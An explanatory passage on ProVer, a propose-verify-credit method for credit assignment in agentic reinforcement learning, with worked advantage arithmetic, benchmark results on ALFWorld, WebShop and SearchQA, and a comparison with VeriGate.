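The gate also does nothing about lucky solutions like C in the pencil problem, because groups with mixed outcomes get ordinary outcome rewards. However, it protects correct but unusual solutions like B from a PRM that might reject them.

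### A judge picks the steps and new attempts test them

The third combination uses a learned model only to decide where to look. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) presents ProVer (propose, verify and credit), a method for training agents, which act in an environment over many turns.

1. **Propose.** The program takes a group of eight attempts in which one, two or three succeeded, and selects the shortest success. A judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compares it with the failures and picks up to four consecutive turns that seem to have made the difference.
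2. **Verify.** The program restores the environment to its state just before those turns and lets the policy finish the task eight times. It does the same from the state just after them. The difference in success rates is the estimated value of the turns.
3. **Credit.** If the difference is positive, the program adds it to the advantage of those turns. Otherwise it changes nothing.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeeded. This version of GRPO only subtracts the mean, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the policy succeeds in two of eight tries starting before the chosen turns and in six of eight starting after them, its success rate rises by 0.5. Those turns get an advantage of 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, and the rest of the attempt keeps 0.75.

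The judge's assessment is never used as a reward, so a policy doesn't benefit from producing turns the judge picks unless those turns also pass the test. This is an important difference from DM-PRM, which trains agents directly on a model's answers about each step.

The table shows the average success rate on ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia. CriticSearch uses the same judge to score every action, and uses those scores directly.

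| Training | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| GRPO with the judge's scores (CriticSearch) | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| ProVer | 59.4% | 64.4% |

The second row rules out the explanation that ProVer does better because it samples more. The third suggests that testing the judge's choice is better than trusting its scores. The averages come from three evaluation runs, which may not show how much results would vary if the team repeated the training.

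Which turns the judge picks also matters. When the program picked turns at random and tested them in the same way, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.7%, no better than plain GRPO. On SearchQA, only 19.5% of the random picks passed the test, compared with 62.5% of the judge's. A more capable judge did not help. As the judge, the full GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4-mini on all three tasks, and a 9-billion-parameter open model did about as well as the mini model on ALFWorld.

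These gains are somewhat puzzling because Setlur and colleagues argue that measuring progress with the policy itself adds nothing to outcome training. But their argument concerns the average update over many attempts. With only eight attempts per task, GRPO's estimate of which turns mattered is very noisy, and ProVer may help mainly by estimating more precisely how much a few of those turns mattered.

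Its own estimates are also noisy, and keeping only the positive ones introduces a bias. Suppose the chosen turns are useless, and the policy succeeds half the time from either state. With eight tries from each, the turns still appear helpful about 40% of the time, and the average bonus is about 0.10. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias. More tries would reduce it but require more compute.

With ProVer, the 4-billion-parameter policy generated 2% to 17% more text, but each training step took 10% longer on ALFWorld and 62% longer on SearchQA. The method also needs an environment that the program can restore exactly, which is easy in a simulated shop but often impossible on a live website.

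ProVer and VeriGate each handle some cases that the other doesn't. ProVer does nothing when all eight attempts fail, which is when VeriGate uses its PRM. In groups with a few successes, ProVer can identify the turns that mattered, whereas VeriGate credits every step equally. Nobody appears to have tried the two together. Neither would detect a lucky step in a successful attempt, because ProVer's test has the same limitation as Monte Carlo labels.
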